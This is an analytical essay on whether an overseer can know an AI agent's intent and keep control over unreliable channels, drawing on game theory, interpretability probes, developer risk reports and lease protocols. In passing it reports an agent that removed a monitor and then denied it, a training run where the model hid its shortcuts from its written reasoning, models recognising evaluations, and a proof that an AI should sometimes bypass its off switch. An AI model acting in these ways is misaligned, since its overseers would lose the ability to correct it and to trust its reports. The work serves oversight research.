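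The result shows that even a perfectly reliable exchange of everything else cannot substitute for common knowledge of the rule. This is not very surprising, since once both records are known, the rule and the choice amount to nearly the same information.

The theorem covers only choices that the agent doesn't announce and no one else sees. Sierra Miranda and Studer deal with visible actions in a second example, the card game Hanabi. The players cooperate to lay down cards in order, starting with a 1, and each can see everyone's cards except their own. In a simplified position, Bea holds a 1, Cal holds a 2, and it is Ann's turn to give a hint. If Ann tells Bea about the 1, Bea will play it. But Ann can get both cards played with one hint by telling Cal about the 2, provided Bea infers from this that she herself holds a 1. Bea then plays the 1, and Cal follows with the 2.

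Ann's strategy is to give Cal the hint if Bea has a 1, and otherwise to tell Bea that she has no 1. If Bea knows this strategy, she can infer from the hint to Cal that she has a 1. Otherwise she learns nothing about her own card, because Ann might have given Cal the hint anyway. Ann can give the hint safely only if she also knows that Bea knows the strategy.

The agent's report "paused, will wait for you" is a visible action of this kind. What the overseer can learn from it depends on which reporting strategies the agent might be using.

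| The agent's reporting strategy | Does the overseer know it? | What she learns from "will wait for you" |
|---|---|---|
| Sends the report only if it is set to wait | Yes | The agent is set to wait |
| Sends the report only if it is set to wait | No | Nothing certain, because it might send the report in any case |
| Always sends the report | Yes | Nothing about whether it is set to wait |

In the second row the agent is honest, but that doesn't give the overseer knowledge of its intent. She would need to rule out the third row, and agents' reports about themselves are not always true. ABC News reports that one of the OpenAI agents removed a monitor and then told its user that it had not.

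A promise has the same problem. If the agent writes "I promise to wait", the overseer has to know that it makes such promises only when it will keep them. If it adds "my promises are always true", she needs to know the same about that sentence. Each new assurance comes from the agent whose strategy is in doubt, so she can't settle the doubt by asking for more. Her knowledge has to come from outside the conversation, for instance from how the company built the agent.

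Promises can still be useful if the company revokes the agent's access whenever it breaks one. An agent that values its access has a reason to keep its promises, whatever else it wants. The overseer may then be able to predict its behaviour without learning its aim, but only if the agent expects the company to notice a broken promise.

The agent also needs to know the overseer's strategy. If she sends "pause" only when she is about to edit the data, and the agent knows this, it can infer that she wants her edits protected. If she also sends it some nights to save costs, the agent can't tell which reason she has. For her to rely on its understanding, she must also know that it knows how she uses the word.

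She may not even be able to tell that she lacks this knowledge. When knowledge is defined by views, a party that doesn't know a fact always knows that it doesn't. In Sierra Miranda and Studer's model, this always holds if all strategies are common knowledge. Otherwise it can fail, because a party may be unable to rule out that it knows the fact. They also prove that a computer can check any statement in their model that has a fixed number of levels, such as "the agent knows that she knows its rule". They leave open whether a computer can always do this for common knowledge.

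### Reading what the agent writes

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act. If the overseer can read this text, she sees more than the agent's actions and reports, and she may be able to distinguish two aims that lead to the same behaviour. An agent with the rating aim, for example, might write that it had better wait because she will check the log.

But the agent produces this text too, so the overseer has to know how it relates to what the agent will do. Training can change that relation. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts, or ways of scoring well without doing the task properly, accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*,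 words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning over the course of the run, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Someone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was improving. If the signs in the solutions are a fair measure of how many shortcuts it took, the number of unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled, because 1.26 × 36.4% is about four times 11.2%. In a comparable run where the grading process no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the decline. The run was small and not part of any model that Google released, and the exact figures may not carry over to other models.

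Dragan and Popa give the run as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. That policy helps keep the reasoning informative but doesn't make it complete. Even at the start of the run, before the penalty had much effect, the model left about one shortcut in nine unmentioned. So an overseer who finds no mention of a shortcut still doesn't know whether the agent took one.

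She would also need to know whether the agent's reasoning had ever been under such pressure. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on a report Anthropic published in August 2026, lists the exposure of written reasoning to grading pressure among that report's topics and adds "quite a lot". If a model can shape its reasoning at will, the pressure need not come from training. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro is very good at controlling the content of its reasoning, and that nobody knew this when it was released because the benchmark for this ability did not exist yet. Anthropic's alignment researchers use written reasoning as evidence of what a model intended, but treat it cautiously because it may not be faithful.

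### Looking inside the network

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a neural network as it works. Their work could help the overseer more than any report, because it can distinguish two runs in which the agent writes and does exactly the same things. If the network's internal activity differs between the repairs aim and the rating aim, and she can see that activity, her view differs between the two runs.

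She also has to know what the difference means. One common tool is a probe, a small program that researchers train to recognise a pattern in a network's activity. To train a probe for the rating aim, they need examples of networks that have it, which in practice they make by training models to aim for good ratings. The probe may then recognise a pattern that only these deliberately trained models share. An agent that acquired the aim by accident might represent it differently, in which case the probe would not detect it.

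Like good test results, a probe can therefore provide evidence but not knowledge. Its advantage over self-reports is that an agent that has learned to write reassuring sentences has not necessarily learned to produce reassuring internal activity. The company would risk losing that advantage if it trained the agent until the probe no longer flagged a problem, just as the penalty in Google's run made the written reasoning less informative.

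### What a high probability would rest on

An overseer doesn't need to know the agent's intent in this strict sense. People trust colleagues without being able to rule out every hidden motive, and she may be content to be 99% sure. If so, common p-belief is the natural goal.

With intent, almost all the difficulty lies in justifying the first level of belief, whereas on a lossy channel the first level was easy and the later ones were hard. Suppose the company assesses the agent before the migration and both parties know the result from the start. If it is common knowledge that the assessment found nothing wrong, and that a clean result makes each party at least 99% sure the agent intends to wait, then the higher levels follow and this intent is common 0.99-belief.

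Bayes' rule shows what kind of evidence can do this. For two possible aims A and B,

odds of B after the evidence = odds of B before × (probability of the evidence given B) / (probability of the evidence given A).

If both aims lead the agent to wait every night, the fraction is 1, and even a thousand nights of waiting do not change the odds. Suppose that the overseer starts with a 5% probability of the rating aim, and that a probe raises the alarm for 90% of agents with that aim and 10% of agents with the repairs aim. If the probe raises no alarm, the probability of the rating aim falls to about 0.6%. But if the probe cannot detect a rating aim acquired by accident, and raises the alarm equally often for both aims, the probability stays at 5%. The result depends on how well the probe works on agents that acquired the rating aim by accident, and researchers have no examples of such agents.

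A second copy of a text can make up for the loss of the first, but running five copies of a model, or asking one to check another, does not make the risk of a wrong aim independent across copies. If that risk is 1%, there is a 1% probability that every copy has the wrong aim and a 99% probability that none does. The harm may also come all at once, on the night when the aim first makes a difference.

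Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is an example of how a developer argues for such a probability. One of its central claims is that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" in the models it covers. Misalignment here means having aims that conflict with what the developer wants, and it is pervasive if it is not confined to particular contexts. Four supporting claims draw on experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to produce bad aims, the training these models received, and an assessment of the models themselves. Two of these claims are that such misalignment is "unlikely", and the other two are that it is "somewhat unlikely".

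Several moderate arguments can add up to a strong one if they would fail for different reasons. If four independent checks each had a 0.2 probability of missing a bad aim, all four would miss it only about once in 600 times. But the assessment may fail if a model can recognise when someone is evaluating it, and if earlier models could too, the experience with them is also less reassuring than it looks. The arguments would then fail together. One limitation Anthropic lists for its case is that models may be aware of evaluations more often than it believes.

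For misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, Anthropic argues instead that the expected harm is low, which allows that such misalignment may exist. This seems the right way to treat an aim like the one that changes once the agent has access to the payment system, since no assessment can try every context.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined this case for METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to consider the risk of catastrophic harm low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was relatively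 lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

On this assessment, the most secure belief about these models concerns what they can do. It supports a high probability that the agent will not cause a catastrophe, which is different from a high probability that it intends to wait for the overseer. This belief also weakens with each more capable model, whereas good evidence about the agent's aims would still count if the agent became more capable.

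## Models and experiments with humans and AI systems

Most of the results so far come from work on processors, generals and game players, but some researchers have modelled a human and an AI directly. Each of their models assumes that the two have common knowledge of some things, usually the rules of the game and often much more, and its guarantees depend on that assumption.

### An alarm clock without a display

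*Unattainability of Common Knowledge in Asymmetric Games with Imperfect Information* (Farestam and Gurov, 2025) describes an alarm clock with two buttons. "Reset" always turns the alarm off, and "on/off" toggles it. The clock has no display, and its owner may have bumped it while asleep, so in the morning he doesn't know whether the alarm is on. His AI assistant can always read from the clock's memory whether the alarm is on, but it can't see which button he presses, and the two never exchange messages.

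Suppose an alarm's owner can press "reset", which always turns it off, or "on/off", which switches it from one state to the other. If he presses "reset", he knows that the alarm is off, and so does the AI, which can see the alarm. Farestam and Gurov prove that this never becomes common knowledge, however often he presses "reset". When the alarm goes from on to off, the AI can't tell which button he pressed. If he pressed "on/off", he doesn't know that the alarm is now off, because he didn't know whether it was on before.

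For two presses of "reset", the chain of runs looks like this:

| Alarm at the start | After the first press | After the second press | Who cannot tell this run from the one below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off ("reset") | Off ("reset") | The owner |
| On | Off ("reset") | Off ("reset") | The AI |
| On | Off ("on/off") | Off ("reset") | The owner |
| Off | On ("on/off") | Off ("reset") | The AI |
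| Off | On ("on/off") | Off ("on/off") | The owner |
| On | Off ("on/off") | On ("on/off") | – |

The last run, in which the alarm is on, is five links from the first, so E⁵ fails in the first run. Each further "reset" adds two links, one through the AI and one through the owner. So n resets produce exactly 2n levels of "everyone knows" if the alarm was off at the start, and 2n − 1 if it was on. Farestam and Gurov remark that five resets are enough to mislead an AI that can follow only ten levels.

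In this game, every message arrives and the AI sees every change immediately. The owner and the AI both know how many times he has pressed a button, and the rules are common knowledge. The difficulty is that the owner sees only the presses, while the AI sees only their effects.

Replacing the "on/off" button with an "on" button that always turns the alarm on would solve this. If the alarm is off after a press, the AI can infer that he pressed "reset", so a single press makes it common knowledge that the alarm is off. For the same reason, an overseer is better off with separate "pause" and "proceed" commands than with one button that switches between them. But this works only if the AI sees the change at a moment that both know exactly. If there is any uncertainty about the delay, the theorem on temporal imprecision applies, and they can reach at most one of the weaker states, such as ε-common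 knowledge.

### Learning what the human wants

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced cooperative inverse reinforcement learning in 2016. In this model, a human and a robot share the goal of satisfying the human's preferences, but only the human knows what they are. The robot learns about these preferences from the human's actions, so the human may choose some actions partly to teach it.

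Tong (2026) explains in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* that the human and the robot can play optimally by tracking a shared set of probabilities for her possible preferences. Both see the same actions and update in the same way, so she always knows what the robot has learned about her. They must also start from the same probabilities, an assumption that Nayebi (2025) describes in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* as implicit in the model.

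Uncertain delay would prevent the overseer and the agent from maintaining this shared set of probabilities. Suppose the overseer corrects three addresses by hand to show the agent which format she prefers. If she doesn't know how many of the corrections the agent has seen, she doesn't know what it believes about her preferences, or whether a fourth example would teach it anything.

### When an AI should wait for permission

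The off-switch game (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) reduces the problem to a single decision. An AI can take an action, switch itself off, or let a human decide whether to allow the action or switch the AI off. The AI and the human both want the best outcome for the human, but only the human knows how good the action would be.

Suppose the agent is considering whether to delete a folder. It thinks there is a 60% chance that the overseer wants the folder gone, which would make the deletion worth 10, and a 40% chance that she needs it, which would make it worth −10. Deleting the folder at once has an expected value of 2, and switching off has a value of 0. If the agent waits, she allows only a good deletion, so the expected value is 6. In general, if u is the value of the action, waiting is at least as good as either alternative because

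E[max(u, 0)] ≥ max(E[u], 0),

where E stands for the expected value. An AI that is uncertain about her preferences therefore has a reason to leave her in control, but the argument assumes that she knows everything relevant that the AI knows.

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. In its main example, a human wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The AI has code that works on only one version, and only the AI knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

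| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Her computer runs version 1.0 | 3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Her computer runs version 2.0 | −1 (nothing is deleted) | 5 |

If the AI always waits, the best the human can do is allow the code on version 2.0 and block it on version 1.0, for an average of 1. If the AI instead runs code for version 1.0 without asking and waits only when it has code for version 2.0, they can average 1.75, and no other pair of policies does as well. So an AI that wants exactly what a perfectly rational human wants should sometimes bypass her off switch.

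Garber and colleagues prove that if the human's observations include everything useful in the AI's, there is an optimal policy in which the AI always waits. They also prove that there is an optimal policy in which the AI never waits if its observations include everything useful in the human's.

If the AI can send her a message telling her which code it has, she can make every decision and the average rises to 2. The average is also 2 if she can instead tell the AI which version she has, in which case the AI can make every decision. The two arrangements are equally good by the players' own standard, but only the first leaves her in control. A company that cares about control for its own sake would have to consider this when choosing the direction of the messages.

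Better communication never lowers the best average payoff the pair can achieve, but Garber and colleagues find games in which the AI waits for the human less often when the human has more information or the AI has less. The same can happen when the AI can send more messages or the human can send fewer. An overseer therefore can't assume that a few more status reports will make an agent ask for permission more often.

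Garber and colleagues assume that the structure of the game is common knowledge, including the payoffs, the probabilities and what each player can observe. They also assume that waiting does not reduce the payoffs, and they cite earlier work by Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave showing that the original result depends on this second assumption.

Uncertain delay lowers the value of waiting. In the folder example, suppose the agent does nothing unless permission arrives in time, which happens with probability s. Waiting is then worth 6s, while deleting the folder at once is worth 2. If s is below one third, an agent that cares only about the overseer's interests will delete the folder without waiting for her. That may be the right choice by the standard of the game, but it makes her ability to switch the agent off depend on her phone working.

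### Asking, trusting and overseeing

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) extends the off-switch game, which ends after one action, to a long series of steps. At each step, a trained AI proposes an action and chooses "play" to go ahead or "ask" to defer, while the human simultaneously chooses "trust" or "oversee".

| | The human chooses "trust" | The human chooses "oversee" |
|---|---|---|
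| The AI chooses "play" | The proposed action goes ahead | The proposed action goes ahead |
| The AI chooses "ask" | The proposed action goes ahead | The human may replace the action or shut the AI down |

The overseer can't stop an AI that chooses "play". Overman and Bayati deliberately withhold that power because they want to know what would lead an AI to ask when nothing forces it to.

Their main guarantee is that if the AI gains by switching from "ask" to "play" in some situation, the human doesn't lose by it. This needs two conditions. The game must be a Markov potential game, which means that one shared quantity Φ rises or falls by exactly as much as a player's own expected score whenever that player alone changes policy. The scores then have the form

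The AI's score is a shared term, Φ, plus a term that depends only on the human's policy, and the human's score is Φ plus a term that depends only on the AI's policy.

The other condition is that the human's extra term doesn't fall when the AI plays instead of asking, so she gets no separate benefit from being asked. If the AI gains by switching to "play", Φ must have risen, because the AI's own extra term stays the same. The human's extra term hasn't fallen, so her score hasn't fallen either.

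Giving the two players the same score is the simplest way to meet both conditions, but it makes the guarantee trivial, because whatever helps one helps the other. The hard part is building an AI that pursues that score, which is the problem of intent again. Overman and Bayati also allow for small differences between the scores. If each player's private interests add or subtract at most κ per step, the human can lose at most 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight of each step relative to the one before. When γ is 0.99, even a κ of 0.01 allows a loss of up to 4.

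One proven result applies when the overseer and the agent share a score that penalises unsafe actions and subtracts a little for asking and overseeing. If any pair of policies avoids unsafe actions completely, then under the safe pair that needs the least oversight, neither player can reduce the oversight penalty by changing policy alone without risking an unsafe action.

Overman and Bayati tested this on a grid of 10 by 12 squares. They trained an AI to find a short route and then placed lava on that route. The simulated human could recognise lava but didn't know the way, and picked a random safe move when overseeing. The AI and the simulated human learned by trial and error over 5,000 rounds. The rate of unsafe moves fell from about 15% to zero within the first 2,500 rounds, while their rates of asking and overseeing fell from about 50% to 28%. They learned to intervene near the lava but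 not elsewhere.

They also built 144 office and household tasks with risky steps, such as giving guests access to a smart lock, and trained two language models of about 30 billion parameters to play the game. Because one of the models played the human, the experiment shows that two such models can learn to coordinate, but it gives little evidence about whether a model could coordinate with a real person, who may be tired and using a phone.

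The players don't need to know each other's policies in advance, since they can learn them. But both see the current situation at every step and choose at the same time, so the situation is common knowledge. If the overseer sees the situation late, she may choose "trust" for a step the agent is no longer taking.

A lost reply does more harm in the Oversight Game than in the off-switch game, where an agent does nothing while it waits for an answer. In the Oversight Game, if the agent chooses "ask", the action goes ahead unless the overseer chooses "oversee". If the task requires a risky step and the overseer's correction may get lost, no pair of policies is completely safe, so the guarantee about safe policies no longer applies. For the game to suit a link that can lose messages, its rules would have to block an action when a request goes unanswered.

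### What a request for help means

The players in the Oversight Game have no private information. Tong's model, published in July 2026, uses the same moves, but only the human knows her preferences and only the AI knows how good its proposed action is.

In Tong's example, a warehouse robot is about to grab an item from a high shelf. The robot's sensors show that a bracket has partly collapsed and the stack will probably fall, but the operator can't see this. She thinks there is a 30% chance of such a hazard, in which case she values the grab at −840 on average. Otherwise she values it at 430. Her expected value is 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49, so she would let the robot proceed.

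The robot could ask, which would lower the payoff by 100. But suppose the operator treats a request as routine and infers nothing about the shelf from it. She would still expect a value of 49 and let the robot proceed. The robot can predict this, so it doesn't ask. The stack falls even though both wanted to avoid the accident, the robot knew it was coming, and the link worked perfectly.

The outcome changes if both know that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard. The operator can then infer from a request that the grab is worth −840, and she stops it. The robot isn't sure of her preferences either. It thinks there is a 0.5 probability that she minds accidents this much. Otherwise, she would be content with the grab even if it damaged the shelf. On average, the rule still improves the outcome by 0.3 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96.

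With this rule, asking is worthwhile whenever the probability that she minds is above 100/840, or about 12%. This threshold doesn't depend on how common hazards are, because a request removes her doubt. Without the rule, she would step in only if she already thought a hazard was more than about 34% likely.

As in the examples from Sierra Miranda and Studer, the strategy has to be known. The operator and the robot need common knowledge of what a request means, and a rule established before work starts can provide it. An agent that sends requests for many trivial reasons would weaken the signal, even if it asked about every real hazard.

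Tong also assumes that the players' shared probabilities, which they compute from everything both have seen, are common knowledge at every round. To study delay, Tong considers an operator who takes a request into account only from the next round on. The robot may then have to make a request that has no effect in the current round so that she will take it into account later. If the robot asks in every round while the hazard lasts, the 12% threshold rises to 12%/γ, where γ is again the weight of each round relative to the one before.

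For a lag of d rounds, the same calculation gives a threshold of 12%/γᵈ. With γ at 0.9, that is about 13% for one round and 34% for ten. Beyond twenty rounds it exceeds 100%, so asking in this way is never worthwhile. If the lag is uncertain, the robot also can't tell whether the operator has taken its request into account, and their probabilities are no longer common knowledge.

Without requests, she can still learn from accidents. In Tong's example, each grab from the damaged shelf has a 90% chance of dropping the item or toppling the stack, and neither ever happens with a sound shelf. She can therefore infer the hazard from a single accident, but only after the damage has occurred.

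### How many messages agreement takes

In these games, an AI has one human to consider. In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2026) asks how much communication any number of humans and AIs need to agree on many tasks. For each task, a function gives every possible state a value between 0 and 1, which could measure how well that state serves a customer. Each party estimates the value from its own information and starting beliefs. They agree if their estimates for every task are within ε of each other with high probability.

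Nayebi proves that, for some tasks and starting beliefs, N parties with M tasks need to exchange at least on the order of

M × N² × log(1/ε) bits.

Greater intelligence or computing power doesn't help, because the bound is only on communication. Nayebi concludes that nobody can encode all human values in an AI system, and that people should agree on a short list of the most important ones.

The bound becomes an obstacle only if the number of tasks or parties is enormous. For one overseer and one agent with a thousand tasks and an ε of 0.01, the formula gives about 27,000 bits before accounting for an unknown constant. That is roughly three kilobytes, less than many emails.

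Nayebi proves a higher bound for a narrower class of procedures, in which the parties first settle on shared starting beliefs and no single bit can change anyone's mind too much:

M × N² × (D × ν + log(1/ε)) bits.

Here ν measures how far apart the parties' starting beliefs are, and D is the number of possible states in the smallest task. A record with 40 yes/no fields has about a trillion possible states, so this bound can be impractical to meet even with two parties and one task. The parties could avoid it by starting with the same beliefs or by using a procedure outside the class.

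Nayebi's model uses blocks of states, as Aumann's does, and makes the strong assumption that everyone's blocks are common knowledge throughout the conversation. The overseer doesn't know what the agent has observed, but she always knows which states it could tell apart. Nayebi's 2025 paper explains that this remains true because the parties know each other's blocks at the start and every message arrives, so each can work out how a message has changed the others' blocks.

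Uncertain delay breaks that step, because the sender no longer knows whether the recipient's blocks have changed. The lower bounds should still hold. Nayebi intends the model as a best case, with ideal delivery and no attempt to mislead, and argues that real conditions can only make agreement harder. But the procedures for reaching agreement would need changes. If the overseer and the agent take turns over an asynchronous channel, each reply can show that the previous message arrived, so they can keep going, although nobody can say when the conversation will end. On a lossy channel, one missing message would halt the conversation unless the sender resends it.

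### Do people recognise common knowledge?

All these models assume that players reason perfectly, but people lose track after a few levels of "she knows that he knows". Psychologists have therefore asked whether common knowledge affects what people do.

De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026), in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, describe earlier experiments in which participants imagined being one of two hunters. Each hunter could try to meet the other and catch large prey, or settle for small prey alone. Participants were more likely to choose the joint hunt if they learned about the large prey from a public smoke signal than from a series of one-way messages.

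This doesn't prove that they thought about each other's knowledge. De Freitas and colleagues point out that corals use the full moon to release their eggs and sperm at the same time without knowing anything about one another. A public signal might affect people in a similarly direct way.

In the first of two studies, participants read stories about two people, such as Edward and his neighbour Sally, who both learn of a car crash. In the public version, they see it together. In another, a roommate tells Sally about the crash and mentions that Edward saw it, but Edward doesn't know that she knows. In a third, each secretly knows that the other knows. Participants then rated their confidence that the characters knew about the crash and that the characters held two, four or six levels of beliefs about each other's beliefs.

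For the public version, average confidence was 87.7% for the crash itself and 76.2%, 74.1% and 72.5% for two, four and six levels. Confidence fell very little from two levels to six, even as the sentences became harder to follow. Participants judged that a belief of unlimited depth would be justified in 63.3% of the public cases and 23.3% of the cases where only Sally knew about the other's knowledge.

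The second study replaced the stories with videos, such as one in which two security guards see someone spill coffee. When the guards saw the spill in plain view of each other, 89.5% of participants agreed that a belief with 18 levels was justified, compared with 17.5% when the guards were hidden from each other.

So most people distinguish a public event from private knowledge, and they seem to use a shortcut like the one Clark and Marshall described, inferring every level of knowledge from a single situation. A sizeable minority saw common knowledge where there was none, and an overseer who has exchanged a few friendly acknowledgements with an agent could make the same mistake. But the studies measured judgments about fictional characters, and people may be more careful when their own work is at stake.

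People also have to interpret silence. In *An agent-based model of the formation and evolution of common ground*, Ye, Jung and colleagues (2026) simulated a population in which replies often went unnoticed. They found that shared understanding spread when senders took silence as rejection but could collapse when they took it as acceptance.

### Do language models track who knows what?

In *Beyond Sally-Anne*, Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can use information about what another player knows. In each game, two copies of the same model receive different professions and the same list of four words. They win if they choose the same word without communicating. In one game, the players are a tailor and a surgeon, and the words are "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches". The best choice depends on what the players know about each other.

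| What the players know | Expected choice | How often models agreed on it |
|---|---|---|
| Each knows the other's profession | "Stitches", which suits both | Nearly always for Gemini 3.1 Pro; less than half the time for most models |
| Only the tailor knows the other's profession | "Scalpel", because the surgeon knows nothing about the tailor | Nearly always for Gemini 3.1 Pro; about 20–30% for most models |
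| Neither knows the other's profession | "Bicycle", which suits neither | About 10–30% for most models when told to consider the other player's knowledge; almost never otherwise |

Rocca and colleagues tested 14 models in 1,260 games, using ten sets of professions and words, three levels of knowledge, and three styles of prompt. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro had trouble when neither player knew the other's profession, unless it was prompted to think about what the other player knew.

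The models' written reasoning helps explain the failures. When only one player knew the other's profession, models often ignored or misstated what the other player knew. When neither player knew the other's profession, models most often assumed that the word suggested by their own profession would be obvious to both. In many other games, a model described both players' knowledge correctly and still chose the wrong word.

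An agent that made the first mistake might assume that the overseer knew about a damaged table because the damage was recorded in the agent's own log. But most of the models tested were small, and more capable ones have since been released, so these rates are a poor guide to the best current agents. Each combination of model, prompt and level of knowledge was also tested in only ten games, and each model always played with a copy of itself. Two copies may find the same word obvious for reasons that a human partner wouldn't share.

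Strictly speaking, the prompts do not make it common knowledge who knows what, although Rocca and colleagues say they do. Each copy receives its own prompt, with a sentence such as "They know exactly who you are, and you both know this." That is a private message about a few levels of knowledge, like the father taking each child aside. Those few levels are enough to find the expected word, so the test gives evidence about them but not about common knowledge. Rubinstein's email game would be a more direct test, because each player has to decide whether any number of confirmations is enough.

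Tianqi Song and colleagues propose an experiment on common knowledge in *Who Knows Who Knows?*, a short paper in the workshop volume *ToM4AI 2026* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026). They describe the results they expect but report no actual ones. Several language-model agents would explore a grid, work out the colour of a key and unlock a door together. Some groups would chat freely, others would have to state their own beliefs, and a third set would also have to state what they thought the other agents believed.

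Song and colleagues would count a fact as approximate common knowledge if the agents agreed on it, agreed on what the others believed, acknowledged this to each other and didn't change their minds for at least three turns. They expect the agents that discuss each other's beliefs to do best. But all the agents in the experiment would be able to see the same transcript of the conversation. If each agent's view always included the whole transcript, everything in it would be common knowledge before anyone wrote "I know that you know", as in Halpern and Moses's case of processors that share a memory. Testing whether the agents' statements about belief help would also require groups whose messages arrive separately and sometimes late.

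## Which oversight guarantees can be had

The company doesn't want levels of knowledge for their own sake. It wants guarantees about what the agent and the overseer will do, and five of them cover most of what she could ask for:

- The agent never acts without her approval.
- It stops within a set time of her decision to stop it.
- She knows when it has stopped.
- Control passes between them with no gap and no overlap.
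- Neither of them proceeds unless both will.

None of these mentions knowledge, yet each requires some, and the kind of knowledge determines which channels are good enough.

### What the agent has to know before it acts

In *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action*, Moses (2016) gives a rule, the knowledge-of-preconditions principle, for finding what knowledge a requirement demands. If a condition must hold whenever a party performs some action, the party must know that it holds whenever it performs that action. Moses illustrates this with a cash machine that may pay only customers with enough money in their accounts. The machine loses its connection to the bank and turns away Alice, who has plenty. The bank's rule mentions only her balance, but a machine that paid without knowing the balance would, in some run, pay a customer who had nothing.

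To prove this, suppose the agent deletes a table without knowing that the overseer has approved the deletion. By the definition of knowledge, there is another point where the agent's view is the same but the overseer has not approved. If the agent's view alone determines what it does, it deletes the table there too and breaks the rule. Moses calls an action "conscious" if it depends only on the party's view, but the term does not imply awareness.

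The approval rule therefore requires only one level of knowledge, and only from the agent. The overseer doesn't have to know that her approval arrived, and the agent doesn't have to know whether she knows. One delivered message is enough, even if the channel loses most messages. The rule doesn't guarantee that the work gets done, because the agent waits if the approval is lost.

An approval must also make clear how often the agent may use it. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a system that may buy one item and delegates the purchase to two agents, each with permission to buy one. Each agent knows it has permission, but neither knows whether the other has already bought the item. The system has to check what is left of the permission and reserve it in one indivisible step, so that the agents can't both use it.

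### An approval withdrawn in transit

At 02:00:00 the overseer approves the deletion of the old invoices. Two seconds later she notices a mistake and withdraws her approval. The approval arrives at 02:00:03, and the agent deletes the invoices. The withdrawal arrives at 02:00:06.

The agent knew that the overseer had approved the deletion, and this remains true even if she later withdrew her approval. But she presumably wanted the approval to still be in force when the deletion happened. In that case, by Moses's principle, the agent would have to know when it acted that she had not withdrawn it.

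On a lossy or asynchronous channel, the agent can never know that the overseer's approval still stands, because it would see the same thing if a withdrawal had been lost or were still on its way. With the five-second link, an agent that has heard nothing knows that she had not withdrawn her approval as of five seconds ago, but not whether she has withdrawn it since, and waiting longer doesn't change this. So if she is free to withdraw at any moment, an agent that must never act on a withdrawn approval can never act at all.

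The company has to give something up, and it has several options. The overseer could give an approval that expires at 02:05 and that she can't withdraw before then. Or a withdrawal could take effect only when it reaches the agent. The agent would reply "withdrawn" or "already deleted", and the overseer wouldn't know which until she got the reply.

On the five-second link, with accurate clocks, the agent could also give notice that it will delete the invoices at 02:10:00 and let her object until 02:09:54. If no objection has arrived by 02:10:00, the agent knows that she did not object in time. This would be dangerous on a lossy channel, because a lost objection looks the same as consent. Requiring her approval is safer there, since a lost approval only delays the work.

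Approvals can also arrive too late. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), on the software that surrounds an AI model, describes a case in which someone stops an agent while an approval request is still on the screen, and a late "Allow" then runs the step. The design in *Epistemic-Probabilistic Model for Guarded Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (Nasiri, Arvenaghi and colleagues, 2026) would prevent this if each stop created a new version of the system's state. A program outside the model checks every action against a particular version of the state, and checks again if the version changes before the action goes through. The old "Allow" would fail that second check.

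### Why silence has to mean "stop"

Suppose the agent must stop within 60 seconds of the overseer's decision to stop it. By the same principle, it can write to the database only when it knows that she did not make that decision more than 60 seconds ago.

On a lossy channel, the agent learns about the overseer's decisions only from the messages that reach it. Suppose the latest of these left her phone at 02:00:00, and the agent is still writing at 02:01:05. In another run, she decides at 02:00:01 to stop the agent, but every message she sends after that is lost. The agent receives the same messages at the same times in both runs, so in the second run it is still writing 64 seconds after her decision.

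To keep the guarantee, the agent must stop by itself no later than about 60 seconds after the overseer sent the last message it received. This holds for every procedure on a lossy channel, and also on an asynchronous one, where messages may be late but are not lost. Any time limit on either channel therefore requires the agent to treat silence as an instruction to stop.

On a channel with bounded delay, silence can mean "carry on". With the five-second link, an agent that has received no "stop" by 02:01:05 knows that she sent none before 02:01:00. If she does send one, the agent can stop within five seconds plus the longest time it goes between checks for messages.

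*Agent-time Epistemics and Coordination* (2012) describes a seller who can't promise to deliver goods within a set time of a signing, because word of the signing has to reach the seller first. For the same reason, the agent can't promise to obey "stop" within a minute of the overseer sending it, but it can promise not to work for more than a minute without fresh permission.

### A lease of sixty seconds

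A lease is a permission of this kind. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) introduced the method for computers that keep copies of files from a central server. A workstation might hold a ten-second lease on its copy of a program. During that time, the server blocks any change to the program unless the workstation approves it. If the workstation has crashed or its messages go missing, the server waits until the lease runs out and then makes the change. Lost messages can therefore delay a change, but they never leave the workstation using an outdated copy as if it were current.

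In the migration, an app on the overseer's phone can grant the leases:

1. Every 15 seconds, the agent sends a numbered request and notes the time on its own clock.
2. Unless the overseer has pressed "stop", the app replies with a grant that repeats the number, and notes the time on its own clock.
3. The agent may write until 60 seconds after it sent the request that the grant answers.
4. When she presses "stop", the app sends "stop" and issues no more grants.

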